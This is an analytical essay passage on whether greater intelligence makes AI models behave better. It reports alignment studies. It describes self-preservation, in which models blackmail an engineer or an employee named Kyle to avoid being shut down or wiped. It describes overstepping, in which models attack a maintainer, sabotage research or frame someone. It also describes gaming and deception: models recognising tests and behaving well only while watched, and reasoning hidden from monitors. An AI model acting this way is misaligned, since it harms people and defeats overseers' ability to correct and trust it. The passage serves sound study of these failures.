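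Another reason more capable models can look better than they are is that they may recognise the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2 per cent of runs. The later Anthropic models considered this much more often, and the researchers say they can't tell whether those models have better values or are better at noticing tests. GPT-6 Astra's high rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. It was right, and it may have thought that nobody could get hurt, but the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

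Kutasov and colleagues mention that, among earlier models, Claude Opus 4 was more prone than the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 to serious misconduct in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. This is only one pair of models from one company, but it also goes against the idea that more intelligence reliably brings better behaviour.

### Teaching models the reasons

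The best evidence on the other side comes from the same work by Kutasov and colleagues, who tried to stop this misconduct. They used three tests in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22 per cent of cases.

In one example, a model whose goal was to serve American interests learned that an employee named Kyle was going to wipe it, and that Kyle was having an affair. It reasoned that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", but concluded that its primary directive mattered more. So it had moral knowledge, at least in the sense that it could recognize the act as wrong, but that knowledge did not determine what it did.

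Training the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI behaved well in a similar situation reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI thinking through its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with more of these examples it fell to about 1 per cent.

The researchers then tried a less direct method, training the model on conversations in which an AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma but takes no action and faces no temptation of its own. This training matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much text and improved the model's behaviour on a broader set of tests. The quality of the advice was crucial. Before training, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent, not far below the starting rate.

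This slightly resembles what the third premise describes, since learning to judge other people's dilemmas well changed how the model acted in its own. But the model's developers chose these reasons, wrote them into the training data and adjusted the model until it produced them. The model did not arrive at them by becoming more intelligent. The experiment shows that developers can train a model to act on moral knowledge, which they would not need to do if intelligence alone led it to do so.

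Conduct can also change while ability stays the same. Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the dilemmas when the researchers gave the AI in the story a name other than Claude, and when they added an instruction to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods that reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. Each attempt involved only about half an hour of training on one chip. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures and largely preserved the models' general ability. If ability and conduct were closely linked, it should have been much harder to change one without the other.

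It is unclear how far such training carries over. Anthropic had used its new methods on every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, so Mythos 5 probably had training of this kind and still attacked the maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may work less well on long, difficult tasks than on direct questions. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His account is compatible with that of Kutasov and colleagues, also from Anthropic, who found that some training carried over surprisingly well but that training directly on the test situations did not. Nobody yet has a good theory of which kinds of training will carry over.

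### From current models to a superintelligence

These results count against the claim that conduct improves steadily with intelligence, at least over the range of ability researchers have tested. Conduct might still improve above some threshold that no AI has reached. Hall notes that two-year-olds lack empathy and that consideration for others is still developing in the brain at twenty. A believer in convergence could say that current models are like clever children, and nobody can refute this until there is a superintelligence to observe. But the comparison gives no reason to expect a machine to mature as a child does, since children's brains evolved to develop that way.

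A Kantian can instead reply that Mythos 5 never really grasped that the attack was wrong. When it answered that the attack would harm a real person, it may only have predicted what people would say, like the anthropologist with the feud. This could well be true of current models. But the Kantian needs a way to tell whether a mind has grasped a moral truth without looking at how it behaves. Otherwise every mind that does wrong counts as one that hasn't understood, and no evidence could count against the third premise.

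Good behaviour in current models doesn't tell us much about superintelligence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want on reflection over what a median human would want, though he calls it a close decision. Claude 3 Opus dates from early 2024, and more capable models had long overtaken it when he named it his favourite. He is still very worried about future models. Kutasov and colleagues, who mostly experimented on small and medium-sized models, also say aligning superintelligent AI is an unsolved problem.

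The evidence may also become harder to collect. A superintelligence would presumably recognise almost any test, and one with bad goals would have a reason to behave well until the test was over. Researchers learn a great deal from the reasoning that models write out as they work. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team is therefore working on ways to read a model's internal activity directly.

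Intelligence might still improve the morals of a mind that already wanted to be better. Bostrom thinks a mind will normally protect its final goals, but one exception he lists is a mind whose goals include becoming an agent motivated by values such as compassion. Such a mind would have a reason to look for its own moral mistakes, and greater intelligence would help it find and correct them. Developers would have to give it that goal before it became too powerful to correct, and they would need better evidence than its own answers that they had succeeded.
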